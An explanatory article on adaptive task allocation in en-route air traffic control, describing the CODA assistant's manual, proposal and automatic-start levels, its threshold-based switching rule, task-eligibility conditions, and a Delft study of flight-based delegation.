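# Levels of proactiveness in adaptive task allocation: confirmation, veto and reclaim before a commit point

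## What does it mean for automation to take on tasks proactively?

In adaptive automation, the system initiates changes in its share of the work during operation. This suits jobs in which one person monitors many things at once and the workload varies, such as flying an aircraft or controlling air traffic. The person can do everything when the load is light, and a computer can take over some of the routine work when the load rises and give it back later. The designer has to decide how proactive the computer may be. It could let the operator assign every task, offer to take a task and wait for confirmation, or take the task and leave the operator a chance to stop it.

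In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) use "proactivity" to mean that the system anticipates demand in the near future and starts a recommendation or a bounded action before performance suffers. Their design, which comes from CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant), a European research project on en-route air traffic control, has three levels. At the manual level, the operator allocates every task and the assistant only monitors and informs. At the proposal level, the assistant proposes to take a task and waits for confirmation. At the automatic-start level, the assistant takes an eligible task (one the rules allow it to take in the present situation) and notifies the operator, who can stop it. The design is a specification with a research prototype, not a certified system in a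 control centre.

### The controller's work

An en-route controller looks after aircraft between airports, mostly in cruise. Each controller, or small team, is responsible for a sector, a defined block of airspace. The primary job, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), is to keep the aircraft in that sector safely separated, as efficiently as possible. Separation is the minimum distance required between aircraft. To maintain it, the controller watches a radar display that shows each aircraft's altitude, speed, destination and track, reads weather reports, and talks to pilots and other controllers. The controller also consults flight strips, which are short records of each flight's history and planned course. The controller directs traffic with clearances, permissions or instructions to fly a certain route, level or speed. When an aircraft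 nears the edge of the sector, the controller hands it over to the next sector's controller, and both controllers must understand the conditions of the transfer.

Much of the work around this core is routine. Controllers make radar contact with arriving flights, pass on standard information such as air pressure, assign standard arrival routes and change transponder codes. A transponder is an onboard radio device that answers the radar with a four-digit code, which the ground system uses to match a radar return to a flight. Sometimes a flight needs a new code, for instance because another aircraft nearby already has the same one. The controller spots the need, issues the instruction, checks that the pilot has acknowledged it and updates the record. These tasks are not hard, but they take attention and radio time, and many fall due together when a sector fills up.

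Veyrié and colleagues divide the job in roughly this way. The human controller handles collision prevention at every level, whatever the load, but can delegate part of the work of keeping traffic orderly.

### From a fixed to a changing division of labour

In engineering, function allocation means deciding which functions go to the person and which to the machine. Cummings (2014) observed in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that the problem had been known for more than 60 years with little progress. In the simplest approach, the designer fixes the allocation before the system goes into service, and it doesn't change afterward.

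A fixed split of tasks between a computer and a controller can erode the controller's skills. In the National Research Council's example, the computer always takes decisions A and B and the controller takes all the others. The controller then has little reason to follow the traffic details behind A and B, and after several years may not know how to make those decisions by hand. This might not matter if the computer never failed, but there is no such guarantee for decision-making and planning software. A fixed split also doesn't adjust to workload, so the controller has the same tasks whether the sector is empty at night or full at midday.

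William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, worked on the alternative in the 1970s. His 1975 conference paper, *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*, compared static with dynamic allocation of responsibility and reported a simulation experiment on detecting and correcting failures. In 1976 he used the word "adaptive" in a title, *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility between Supervisor and Computer*. NASA funded part of this research with pilots in mind, and *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, a 1976 progress report by Rouse, Chu and colleagues, has a chapter on approaches to adaptive computer aiding.

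By the end of the decade, the idea had become a rule that a computer could follow. Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, treated the computer as a backup decision-maker that accepts responsibility when the human's workload becomes excessive and gives it up when the workload becomes acceptable again. They described the work with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, in which tasks arrive and wait for someone with limited capacity to handle them. A threshold determines when the computer comes on. CODA, nearly half a century later, also uses thresholds but applies them to more measures than workload.

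When the division of labour changes, whole tasks or parts of tasks can move between human and computer. The National Research Council reported that splitting a task between the two can reduce performance, and cited work by Vortac and Manning in air traffic control suggesting that benefits come only when entire units of behaviour are transferred. CODA's board accordingly shows one owner per task at any moment. Its designers use the term "task ownership" for the displayed record of whether the operator or the assistant is handling a task.

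Veyrié and colleagues call automation adaptive when the system initiates a change in task allocation, adaptable when the human does, and hybrid when either may do so under defined constraints. Older writing uses the terms more loosely. The National Research Council, for example, mostly uses "adaptive" for both system-initiated and human-initiated changes, so readers cannot tell from the word alone who controlled the switching in a given experiment.

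"Hybrid" arguably describes CODA better than its own label, "adaptive". At the manual level, the controller can assign a task directly to the assistant, which is adaptable automation. At the other two levels, the assistant initiates the allocation, which can mean only proposing it or also deciding it. At the proposal level, the assistant proposes an allocation and the controller decides. At the automatic-start level, the assistant does both unless the controller intervenes.

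### Ten levels, and the line between five and six

The usual scale for this difference has ten levels of automation and comes from underwater robotics. It is associated with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, and it later spread into aviation. The table paraphrases the National Research Council's version and adds the nearest CODA level.

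| Level | What the computer does | Nearest CODA level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human takes every decision and action | Manual |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Proposal |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Automatic-start |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | |
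| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human | |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | |

At level 5 the machine acts only if the operator confirms, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. The machine may otherwise do the same work at both levels. If the operator doesn't respond, whether because they are busy, are looking at another part of the screen, or never see the message, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

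At level 5, which human-factors researchers call management by consent, automation acts only after the operator agrees. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects. Unlike management by consent, management by exception therefore has to give the operator enough time to notice, judge and respond. This time is the veto window, which runs from the notification until a veto no longer works.

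CODA's levels match the scale only loosely in two places. CODA's manual level is not quite level 1, because the assistant still monitors and informs. At CODA's automatic-start level, the assistant first takes ownership of the task and later starts to carry it out, whereas level 6 includes only execution. The start of execution is usually the commit point, after which the operator can no longer simply cancel the action. The National Research Council itself describes the levels as qualitative and relative, so the step from 5 to 6 is not a measured quantity.

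### How much is automated, and who takes the initiative

A single ladder combines how much of the work the machine does with who starts it, although a designer can set the two separately. The National Research Council began dividing the ladder into separate scales in 1998. It kept the ten levels for decisions and added a scale for information, which covers functions such as filtering out irrelevant aircraft or estimating time to contact from two aircraft's positions and speeds. A third scale had only two values, depending on whether the human or the automation carries out the chosen action.

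Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a model of four functional stages, which CODA's architecture follows: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. A system can automate each stage to a different degree. For a transponder-code change, acquisition means obtaining the flight's current code and its progress through the sector, and analysis means working out that a change is due. Decision selection means deciding that the change should happen now and who should handle it, and implementation means issuing the instruction and recording the result.

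When a controller accepts a suggested clearance and sends it to the cockpit over a data link with a single keystroke, the machine has done nearly all the work at every stage, but the clearance is not sent until the human presses the key. With a reminder that pops up unprompted, the machine takes the initiative but does almost no work. CODA's three levels differ mainly in initiative. The assistant gathers and analyses information at all of them, and a task that it takes over may involve the same work whether the controller confirmed the takeover or merely did not object. Worse performance under "more automation" may therefore be little evidence about whether an assistant should ask or act, unless the experiment varied who had to take the initiative.

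### What can go wrong for the person watching

All of these arrangements leave a human in charge of work that a machine partly does. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described the resulting jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Researchers have since distinguished several ways these jobs go wrong.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and readiness to act that comes from watching automation instead of doing the work. People notice and remember changes less well when another agent makes them. The 1998 report on air traffic control adds that displaying what the automation is doing is necessary but not sufficient, because people seem to need to make active choices to remember the state of a system. It cites research by Isaac that linked the automatic updating of flight strips to a loss of awareness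 when the radar failed. Designers create intermediate levels of automation partly in the hope of avoiding this problem. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) contrasts these levels with the older practice of assigning a task entirely to either the human or the machine.

Complacency is poor monitoring that comes from trusting automation too much. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people detect failures less well when highly and consistently reliable automation does a task than when they do it themselves. The effect is strongest when they have several other things to do, as air traffic controllers usually do. Making the automation more reliable doesn't solve the problem, because failures become rarer and the monitor is more likely to miss one.

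Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of one's own judgement. An operator may accept a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, or fail to act because no alert appeared. Automation bias concerns how people make decisions, though it overlaps with complacency, which concerns how well they monitor the machine.

The proposal level seems to protect better against the out-of-the-loop problem, because the controller must actively choose every transfer. It protects much less against automation bias, since a busy controller can press "confirm" without thinking. At the automatic-start level, complacency is the more obvious worry because the controller does not have to respond.

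### One code change at three levels

Suppose a flight will soon leave the sector and needs a new transponder code first. CODA's screen shows flights and tasks as cards in two columns, one for the controller and one for the assistant, beside a timeline of what is coming up.

At the manual level, the assistant detects that the code change is pending, displays it and may remind the controller. The card stays in the controller's column. The controller gives the instruction in the usual way or, if other work is pressing, moves the card to the assistant.

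At the proposal level, the card moves to a position between the columns, with a short reason attached, such as a predicted rise in traffic. If the controller confirms, the card moves to the assistant's column and the assistant can carry out the task. If the controller rejects the proposal or never answers, the task stays with the controller. Because the assistant needs confirmation to take over, an offer of help during a very busy spell gives the controller one more item to deal with.

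At the automatic-start level, the assistant announces that it is taking the code change. The notice identifies the flight, gives the reason and shows how long the controller has to object. A veto during that time cancels the transfer. If the controller does nothing, the card moves to the assistant's column, but the controller can still reclaim the task (take it back) until the commit point. Once the instruction has gone out, a controller who disagrees has to send another one to correct it.

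A controller might have good reason to veto even a routine code change. The pilot may still owe a readback of an earlier instruction, or the radio frequency may be congested, and the controller may be delaying the change on purpose. Veyrié and colleagues use such cases to justify the veto, because the assistant's data may not fully represent the controller's plan. In other cases no veto is needed, because the assistant is not allowed to take over the task. This applies to code changes that are part of an abnormal or safety-critical situation, and to any task for a flight in a detected or suspected conflict.

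"Taking" a task also has a narrow meaning in this design. The task's card appears on the assistant's side of the screen, marked as the assistant's to handle, with a notification, a reason and a way to reclaim it. The assistant gains no authority to issue separation clearances or to send pilots the instructions it generates.

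## How do the three levels work, and what moves the system between them?

SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, funded CODA as an exploratory project from September 2023 to February 2026. Nine organisations took part, including the research firm Deep Blue in Rome, the French civil aviation school ENAC, the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, and IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations. CODA's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) set the goal of moving the idea from technology readiness level 1 to level 2, the lowest two steps on a nine-step scale that ends with systems proven in service.

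The same document lists two large starting assumptions: that employers may assess controllers' mental states in real time, and that reliable AI assistants will exist to carry out the delegated work. CODA did not set out to build those assistants. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, calls the system an "enabler", the part that determines when to help and how much. The project also considered responses other than moving tasks. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the European Commission's research portal, mentions switching on extra tools and asking for a busy sector to be split in two.

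Marsman, Lingam and colleagues describe an early version of the design in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*. They drew up fourteen adaptation strategies from the literature and discussed them with three former controllers. They left the number of levels open and assumed "for the time being" that the controller could not override the system. The former controllers warned that no two traffic situations are the same and that the assistant must not interfere with the plan a controller has in mind. In the 2026 specification, the controller can override the assistant at every level.

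### Three workshops

The specification is based on three design workshops at ENAC in Toulouse. On 22 November 2023, four expert en-route controllers and three student controllers spent three hours listing routine work that an assistant might support and work it should never touch. On 24 July 2024, two expert controllers and two engineering students specialising in data visualisation reviewed the first interactive screens for two hours. In the last workshop, dated 2/3 October 2024, two expert controllers reviewed the final interface for two hours. Members of the research team led every session.

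All eight expert controllers were instructors at ENAC with more than 15 years of experience. The researchers took structured notes, grouped the comments into themes and turned each theme into a design requirement. One remark about unclear ownership or a veto period that was too short could be enough to change the design, so they did not simply count how often a comment came up.

This is a reasonable way to find out what controllers would object to, but it cannot show that the design works. Veyrié and colleagues did not measure effects on workload, response time, traffic awareness or safety, and they present their results as requirements for a system that others still have to test. They also note that their participants may be more open to automation than European controllers in general. The most specific demands about timing come from the October workshop, which had two participants.

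### Why three levels

The levels differ in what the controller must do before the assistant gets a task: assign it, confirm it, or not object. The level doesn't change which work is open to delegation in principle, and raising it doesn't hand over the whole sector. Delegation applies to a particular task, a particular flight, or a group of tasks visible on the controller's screen, so the assistant could have two cards at the automatic-start level while the controller keeps twenty.

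Veyrié and colleagues chose three levels as a compromise. More levels would let the assistant adjust its help more finely, but controllers would find it harder to remember which level was active and what the assistant might do next, a problem human-factors researchers call mode confusion. With only two levels, manual and automated, there would be no distinction between an offer and an action. Participants in the July 2024 workshop agreed that three levels were enough to keep a workable picture of the system in mind. Nobody has compared the three-level version with a two-level or four-level one, so the choice rests on a judgement about memory and attention.

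### What the system measures

Three indices determine the level.

The traffic index, T, describes the demand from the traffic itself. It is based on the number and density of aircraft, flights entering and leaving the sector, converging routes and the traffic forecast.

The task index, L, describes the routine work that comes with the traffic, such as radio contacts, code changes and handovers. It uses logged events from the controller's workstation and the number of tasks still waiting. T and L can differ because a few aircraft may need a lot of coordination with the next sector, while many aircraft in level cruise may need very little.

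The mental-state index, M, reflects workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance, which software estimates from sensor data and behaviour. A high M means the controller has less spare capacity and may need more support. It is not a judgement about fitness for duty. The estimate includes a confidence value because the measurements can be poor or missing.

The former controllers whom Marsman and colleagues consulted said that some stress makes a controller more efficient, and one of the fourteen strategies was to distinguish effective from ineffective stress. The 2026 rule does not make this distinction itself, so unless the software that produces M does, a controller who is alert and working hard could get the same M value as one who is struggling.

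### From readings to a level

Each index has a current value and a predicted value. Both can be low, medium or high, which the system codes as 1, 2 or 3. It then combines the two values into a score:

S = wc·Xc + wp·Xp

Here Xc is the current value of the index, Xp is its predicted value, and wc and wp are weights that add up to 1. A larger wp makes the system react earlier, based on the forecast, instead of waiting for the demand to arrive.

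Veyrié and colleagues publish no values for the weights, thresholds or waiting times, so all settings in the following example are invented. Suppose the current value has a weight of 0.6 and the predicted value 0.4. If traffic is medium now and the forecast is high, the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. If traffic is high now and the forecast is medium, the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. With these weights, a current peak raises the score more than a predicted one. Swapping the weights would swap the two scores.

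The system calculates a score for each index and takes the largest as its overall score. It then compares that score with a threshold, as the table shows.

| Change of level | Condition | Invented setting |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to proposal | The score stays at or above a threshold for a minimum time | 1.9 for 1 minute |
| Proposal to automatic-start | The score stays at or above a higher threshold for a minimum time, and the mental-state estimate is reliable | 2.5 for 1 minute |
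| Automatic-start to proposal | The score stays at or below a threshold for a minimum time, or the mental-state estimate becomes unreliable or unavailable | 2.1 for 2 minutes |
| Proposal to manual | The score stays at or below a lower threshold for a minimum time, or the mental-state estimate becomes unreliable or unavailable | 1.5 for 2 minutes |

The threshold for going up a level is higher than the threshold for coming back down. This gap, called hysteresis, prevents rapid switching between levels, just as it stops a thermostat from repeatedly turning a boiler on and off. Minimum waiting times, or dwell times, serve the same purpose by preventing a brief spike in the score from changing the level. Veyrié and colleagues suggest that the wait before stepping down should be at least as long as the wait before stepping up, so that help doesn't stop at the first lull.

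The following example of one busy period uses the invented settings and assumes that traffic always has the highest score, each situation lasts long enough to satisfy the dwell time, and the mental-state estimate is reliable throughout.

| Situation | Current | Predicted | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sector | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Manual |
| Traffic building, peak forecast | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | Proposal |
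| Peak arrives, some easing forecast | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | Automatic-start |
| Traffic eases, another peak forecast | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | Automatic-start |
| The second peak drops out of the forecast | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Proposal |
| Traffic light, moderate traffic forecast | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | Manual |

A score of 2.4 appears twice, with a different level each time, because it is too low to trigger automatic start when the score is rising but not low enough to end it when the score is falling. A controller who knows the thresholds therefore still can't work out the active level from the traffic alone. The screen has to show the level all the time, as CODA's interface does.

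The rules connect only neighbouring levels, so even in a sudden burst of traffic the system passes through the proposal level before it reaches automatic start. The specification doesn't say whether the clock restarts at each level. If it does, the controller waits through two dwell times. If the score instead counts towards both thresholds from the beginning, the second change can follow the first almost at once, and the system may leave the proposal level before the controller has answered a single offer.

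The controller can also select the manual level by hand. The four transitions don't cover what happens next if the score is still high. Taken literally, the rule would return the system to the proposal level after a minute.

### One high index or several?

The system takes the largest of the three scores, so one high index is enough to raise the level. If traffic scores 2.6, task load 1.4 and mental state 1.0, and the mental-state estimate is reliable, the overall score is 2.6, which is enough for automatic start with the invented settings. The average would be about 1.7, too low even for a proposal.

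Elsewhere in the paper, Veyrié and colleagues describe stricter conditions than the formula's. High traffic can support a move to the proposal level, but supports a move to automatic start "when combined with" high task demand and reliable mental-state information. High M can support a move upward when traffic or task load also indicates demand. In their worked episode, all three indices indicate a need for help before the assistant starts tasks by itself. The formula, however, would take the system to automatic start if M alone scored 3, even in an almost empty sector. The immediate risk is small because there would be few tasks to take, but a drowsy controller would end up with even less to do.

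A good argument for using the maximum is that one kind of demand can overload a person on its own, and an average would hide it. A controller tied up in difficult coordination needs help even if the number of aircraft is ordinary. This argument is stronger for offering help than for starting it unasked, since a controller can turn down an unnecessary offer. The designers could keep the maximum for the step to the proposal level and require two high indices for the step to automatic start. This would also bring the formula close to their own description.

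Because the overall score is a maximum, the value of the mental-state index M does not affect it when T or L is higher. Confidence in the estimate of M still matters, because the assistant may start tasks automatically only when that estimate is reliable. When traffic is high, the assistant may therefore start tasks by itself if reliable sensor readings indicate that the controller is coping well, but may only propose them if the sensors have failed. Caution about missing information is sensible, but in these cases the rule does not lower the level in response to evidence that the controller is coping well.

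### When the mental-state estimate disappears

The paper gives two accounts of what should happen when the estimate is missing or unreliable. In the general description, the system continues with traffic and task load alone, and the operating organisation's configured safety policy either caps it at the proposal level or keeps it at manual. In the list of transitions, losing the estimate moves the system from automatic start to proposal, and also from proposal to manual, with no exception for a policy that allows proposals without the estimate.

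The difference matters most when traffic is heavy. If the score is 2.6 and the headset stops sending usable data, then under the general description, with proposals allowed, the assistant goes back to offering tasks instead of starting them. Under the list, the system drops to the proposal level and then to manual. Because the step up from manual needs only a high score for traffic or task load, the system would return to the proposal level after a minute and, still without a reliable estimate, drop to manual again.

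The meaning of "becomes" determines whether the system would keep switching between levels. If losing the estimate counts as a single event, the system drops once, returns to the proposal level and stays there. If the system checks the condition continuously, it keeps switching while traffic stays heavy. The dwell times don't prevent this because the list applies them to the score, not to the loss of the estimate. Deleting the condition from the last transition would solve the problem for organisations that allow proposals without the estimate. Organisations that want manual control when the estimate is missing would need a matching condition on the upward transition.

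### What happens to tasks the assistant already has?

A change of level determines what the assistant may do next. Veyrié and colleagues explain what happens when the controller takes a task back, but not what happens to tasks already in the assistant's column when the system lowers its own level.

This would usually matter little, because the level drops after the score has been low for a while, when the controller has time for a few extra tasks. But the system can lose the mental-state estimate during a peak. If the assistant had eight tasks at that moment and returned them all, the controller would have eight more things to do because a sensor had failed, even though the traffic hadn't changed.

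The specification supports two readings of the manual level. It says this level preserves "full ATCO task ownership" (ATCO usually stands for air traffic control officer), which suggests that every task goes back to the controller. But it also lets the controller assign tasks to the assistant there, so the assistant can evidently own tasks at that level. The second reading is safer when only the sensor has failed. The assistant would take no new tasks and would finish those it had, unless the controller wanted one back.

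It wouldn't help if the assistant failed, since the controller would then have to take over all its tasks at once. Marsman and colleagues' strategy was to never let the assistant take so many tasks, or such demanding ones, that the controller could not safely take them all back. The switching rule in the 2026 specification has no such limit. A limit would have to be lowest when the controller is busiest, which is also when the assistant has the most reason to take more tasks.

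Returning tasks could also make the level unstable, because the assistant's help can lower the score that triggered the help. CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) describes this kind of feedback for the mental-state forecast. When the controller delegates a flight, the software removes it from the controller's traffic and recalculates the forecast.

The task index could behave in the same way if it counts only the controller's own tasks. Suppose current task load is high and predicted load is medium, which gives a score of 2.6 and triggers automatic start. The assistant takes several tasks, so current load falls to medium and the score to 2.0. This is below the invented threshold of 2.1, so the level drops two minutes later. If the tasks then go back to the controller, current load becomes high again and the cycle repeats.

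The dwell times would slow this cycle down but not stop it. Each reading has only three possible values, so one step in the current value moves the score by 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 gap between the invented thresholds. A wider gap would prevent the problem in this case. So would counting the assistant's tasks as part of the load, or letting the assistant finish what it has started.

### The decision tree and the 215 judgements

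Three indices, each with a current and a predicted value, give six readings. Each reading can take three values, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations. Nobody could teach controllers a table of that size, and a safety analyst would struggle to check it.

Veyrié and colleagues therefore use a decision tree to sort the 729 combinations into a small number of groups, which they call risk envelopes. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether current traffic is high. Each answer leads to another question or to one of three recommendations: increase the automation, decrease it or leave it alone. The designers limited the tree's depth to about four questions, and a tree four questions deep has at most 16 end points. A stable, low-risk envelope typically leads to no change, while one with rising demand often leads to an offer of help.

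Each path through the tree is also a short, readable rule, so an analyst can look for dangerous branches and remove them before the system goes into use. The interface can turn a path into an explanation for the controller, for example that automation is increasing because traffic is high or will soon be high.

The tree loses some detail because a path with four questions can use at most four of the six readings. It also doesn't take the active level as an input, so it can recommend an increase when the system is already at the top level, and it has no equivalent of the different thresholds for moving up and down.

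For these reasons the tree can't simply replace the threshold rule, and the designers don't intend it to. The threshold rule runs during operation, and the tree helps people inspect the policy beforehand. But the designers also want the tree to provide explanations to controllers, which works only if the tree and the rule agree. If the rule raised the level because of task load while the tree's path included only traffic, the controller would see a clear but wrong reason. A log of which index crossed which threshold would be more dependable, and the threshold rule already makes one possible.

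The team also sent out short online questionnaires to compare the rules with people's expectations. Each question described a combination of traffic, task load and mental state, and the respondent chose whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same. The team collected 215 of these judgements from project partners, engineering students, student controllers and expert controllers. It used them to inspect and adjust the thresholds and to find where designers and users disagreed.

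More than 70 per cent of the 729 combinations received no judgement, even if no combination was judged twice. The respondents also differed greatly in what they knew. A project engineer's view of when a controller needs help is a different kind of evidence from a controller's, and some respondents were judging a system they were helping to build. Veyrié and colleagues treat the results as preliminary design material and rely on the workshops for evidence of what controllers would accept. The questionnaire is most useful where the groups disagree, because those are the cases to show working controllers first.

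### What the prototype used

The project's simulation was simpler than the full specification. According to CODA, a "simple algorithm" determined when help should begin, and the assistant offered to take complete flights instead of individual tasks. The software estimated mental states over five-minute windows and updated them every minute. Reading data live from the simulator made it unstable, so the team recorded the controller's actions through a separate tablet application. A second controller at another console played the AI.

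Bonelli describes two settings in the March 2025 simulation, which had four controllers. In one, the controller had to approve each proposed flight. In the other, selected flights went to the AI automatically and the controller could take them back. These correspond roughly to the proposal and automatic-start levels. Bonelli concludes only that a simple, flight-based version of the adaptation strategy is feasible and that the project offers guidelines for a fuller one. The results therefore can't show whether the thresholds, dwell times and confidence gate in the 2026 specification would work together.

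### Five minutes' warning

Controllers plan ahead, so a change in what the assistant may do can upset a plan they have already made. In the October 2024 workshop, the two expert controllers asked to see changes of level in advance, as colours on the timeline beside the tasks. They wanted the display to cover five to six minutes into both the past and the future, because a change affects their strategy about five minutes ahead. One comment was that "three minutes becomes uncomfortable".

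Veyrié and colleagues adopted a preview of several minutes as a requirement, but it is hard to provide exactly. The prototype forecast tasks five minutes ahead, which is why it offered flights to the controller between five and two minutes before they entered the sector. To show the level five minutes from now, the system needs the score it will have then, and that score will include a forecast of the following five minutes. An exact five-minute preview would therefore need a ten-minute forecast.

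With the same invented settings, suppose high traffic is forecast for five minutes from now. The current value will then be 3, but the next predicted value could be 1, 2 or 3. The score could therefore be 2.2, 2.6 or 3.0, and only the last two are high enough for automatic start. The timeline could accurately show automatic start as possible, but not as certain.

Even a perfect forecast of traffic and tasks would not give warning of some changes, such as the immediate drop in level when a sensor fails. The preview is more dependable when traffic builds up gradually, and the dwell time then adds a little more notice. A display that distinguished likely changes from confirmed ones would give controllers the planning time they asked for without presenting a change as certain when it may not happen.

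## Which tasks may automation start by itself?

The switching rule determines how much initiative the assistant has, but the assistant may take only eligible tasks, even at the automatic-start level. CODA's designers judge the eligibility of each task, taking the situation into account. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have instead divided the traffic by flight, with the controller handling some aircraft and a computer handling the others. In a NASA simulation, a computer could resolve conflicts between aircraft by itself if its solution stayed within limits on delay, turn, altitude and speed.

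### CODA's five conditions

Veyrié and colleagues treat a task as eligible only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It doesn't directly create, change or replace a clearance that concerns separation or is otherwise critical to safety.
2. It has no direct and immediate effect on separation.
3. Its duration and consequences are limited.
4. The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
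5. Nothing in the local traffic, the coordination with other sectors or the radio communication makes delegation ambiguous.

Some tasks never meet these conditions. The controller always keeps conflict detection and resolution, emergencies, holding clearances (which make an aircraft circle and wait), and any heading, level or speed instruction used to separate or queue aircraft. The specification gives five examples for more routine work.

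| Task | What the assistant may do | When the task stays with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder-code change | Display it, remind the controller, prepare it for approval, or take it over at the automatic-start level | The change is part of an abnormal or safety-critical situation |
| Standard arrival route | Recommend the route or mark the task as pending | The choice affects a conflict or an unsettled arrival sequence, or depends on a local constraint missing from the data |
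| Routine information, such as weather | Remind the controller and show which flight needs it | The information is ambiguous, safety-critical or about abnormal conditions |
| Handover preparation | Monitor the handover, remind the controller or prepare the task for confirmation | The two sectors are still negotiating, the transfer conditions are unusual, or communication is unclear |
| Speed or route change to smooth the flow | Recommend the change | The change serves separation or an emergency, or conflicts with the controller's plan |

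Only the first example mentions automatic start. The other four cover reminders, recommendations and preparation, which leave the action to the controller. The designers evidently intend automatic start for more than code changes, since their busy-sector scenario also includes coordination and routine information. But they don't explain what it would mean for the assistant to start those tasks, so a code change under normal conditions is the only clear case so far.

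### Why the task's name isn't enough

The same instruction can be eligible in one situation and not in another. A speed change may be eligible if it smooths the flow of traffic, but not if it keeps two aircraft apart. Likewise, the assistant may recommend a conflict-free direct route to shorten a flight, but it must not use a direct route to resolve a conflict.

Controllers returned to this point throughout the CODA workshops. In the last workshop, the two participants sorted the project's tasks into critical, not critical and conditional, based on the surrounding traffic, the urgency and how closely each task was linked to other work. A handover is routine if the next sector has accepted the flight on the usual terms. But if the two controllers are still negotiating the flight's altitude, the outcome may affect what the first controller can do with other aircraft. Whether the participants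 considered holding critical depended on how many aircraft were involved. The specification is stricter and never lets the assistant take a holding clearance.

Veyrié and colleagues exclude flights in a detected or suspected conflict because, they argue, detecting a conflict is too closely linked to monitoring separation and choosing a solution to be assigned to the assistant separately. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2022), de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues cite research by Mercer and colleagues in which controllers were less aware of the traffic and used less efficient solutions when automation detected the conflicts and the controllers resolved them. Even a code change can interfere during a conflict, because it takes up radio time and the pilot's attention when the controller may need both.

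A conflict alert can raise CODA's traffic index, which pushes the system towards automatic start, but the exclusion also makes the flights involved ineligible. If more flights are in suspected conflicts when traffic is dense, the assistant may have the most freedom to start tasks by itself when it has the fewest flights to help with. The relief it could offer at those times depends on how many flights remain eligible, which Veyrié and colleagues do not estimate.

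### Can the system recognise the exceptions?

Detected conflicts are easy to handle because control centres already have software that detects them. De Rooij and colleagues describe the tools at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. One alert predicts a loss of separation up to six minutes ahead, and another gives a final warning two minutes ahead. An assistant could refuse tasks for any flight with an active alert.

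Suspected conflicts are harder, because the suspicion may exist only in the controller's mind. Controllers identify most conflicts when a flight first contacts them, and they sometimes wait to see whether the problem disappears. Maastricht's controllers can select two flights and have a tool called VERA calculate how close the flights will come, which adds the pair to a list on the screen. An assistant with access to that list could identify some suspected conflicts, but not those the controller had checked only by eye.

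An assistant could also undo a controller's solution to a conflict. Suppose the controller turns an aircraft off its route so that it passes behind another one. If the turn works, the software no longer predicts a conflict. An assistant looking for shorter routes might then recommend sending the aircraft straight to its exit point, which would bring the conflict back. To prevent this, the assistant would have to check for conflicts on the proposed route as well as the current one. Maastricht's software already lets controllers check a new altitude or heading for conflicts before they send it.

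Such a check detects dangerous geometry, but not every conflict with the controller's plan. The controller may be delaying an instruction to keep several arrival sequences possible, or may expect two aircraft to come close before any software predicts it. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria still need to be turned into testable rules. A computer can't apply "limited consequences" or "ambiguous" without a definition.

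### Dividing the traffic by flight

The Delft approach gives the computer full control of simple flights and leaves complex ones to the controller, which avoids judging every task. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024), de Rooij, Tisza and Borst tested this with six Maastricht controllers, who averaged almost 15 years of experience. Each worked through the same 95-minute simulation of 104 flights, with 15 to 30 in the airspace at a time.

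The computer changed its flights' altitudes to keep them separated from each other and to bring them to the level at which they had to leave the sector. It couldn't turn aircraft or give them direct routes. The controller had to resolve any conflict between one of the computer's flights and one of the controller's own.

As each flight approached, the colour of its label suggested whether the controller or the computer should handle it. Each controller received suggestions based on a different rule. Two rules divided flights by whether they had to change altitude by more than 2,000 feet, and two divided them by geographic sector. Of the last two, one suggested the controller for every flight and the other suggested the computer. The controllers didn't know which rule applied to them, and they could ignore the suggestions or reassign flights at any time.

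Almost all the controllers departed from the suggested division. The controller who was advised to delegate no flights gave the computer 80 per cent of the flight time, while the one who was advised to delegate every flight gave it 77 per cent. Only one controller made a serious effort to follow the suggestions, after noticing that the computer was handling a whole sector.

The controllers handled flights manually for only 23 per cent of the total flight time, but issued 51 per cent of all clearances. They often took a flight, gave it a direct route and passed it to the computer for the rest of the trip. Of the flights that changed hands, 43 per cent spent less than a minute with the controller. The controllers had in effect turned a division by flight back into a division by task, making the decisions themselves and leaving the uneventful parts to the computer. This may be why their workload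 ratings showed no clear relationship with the share of flights they delegated.

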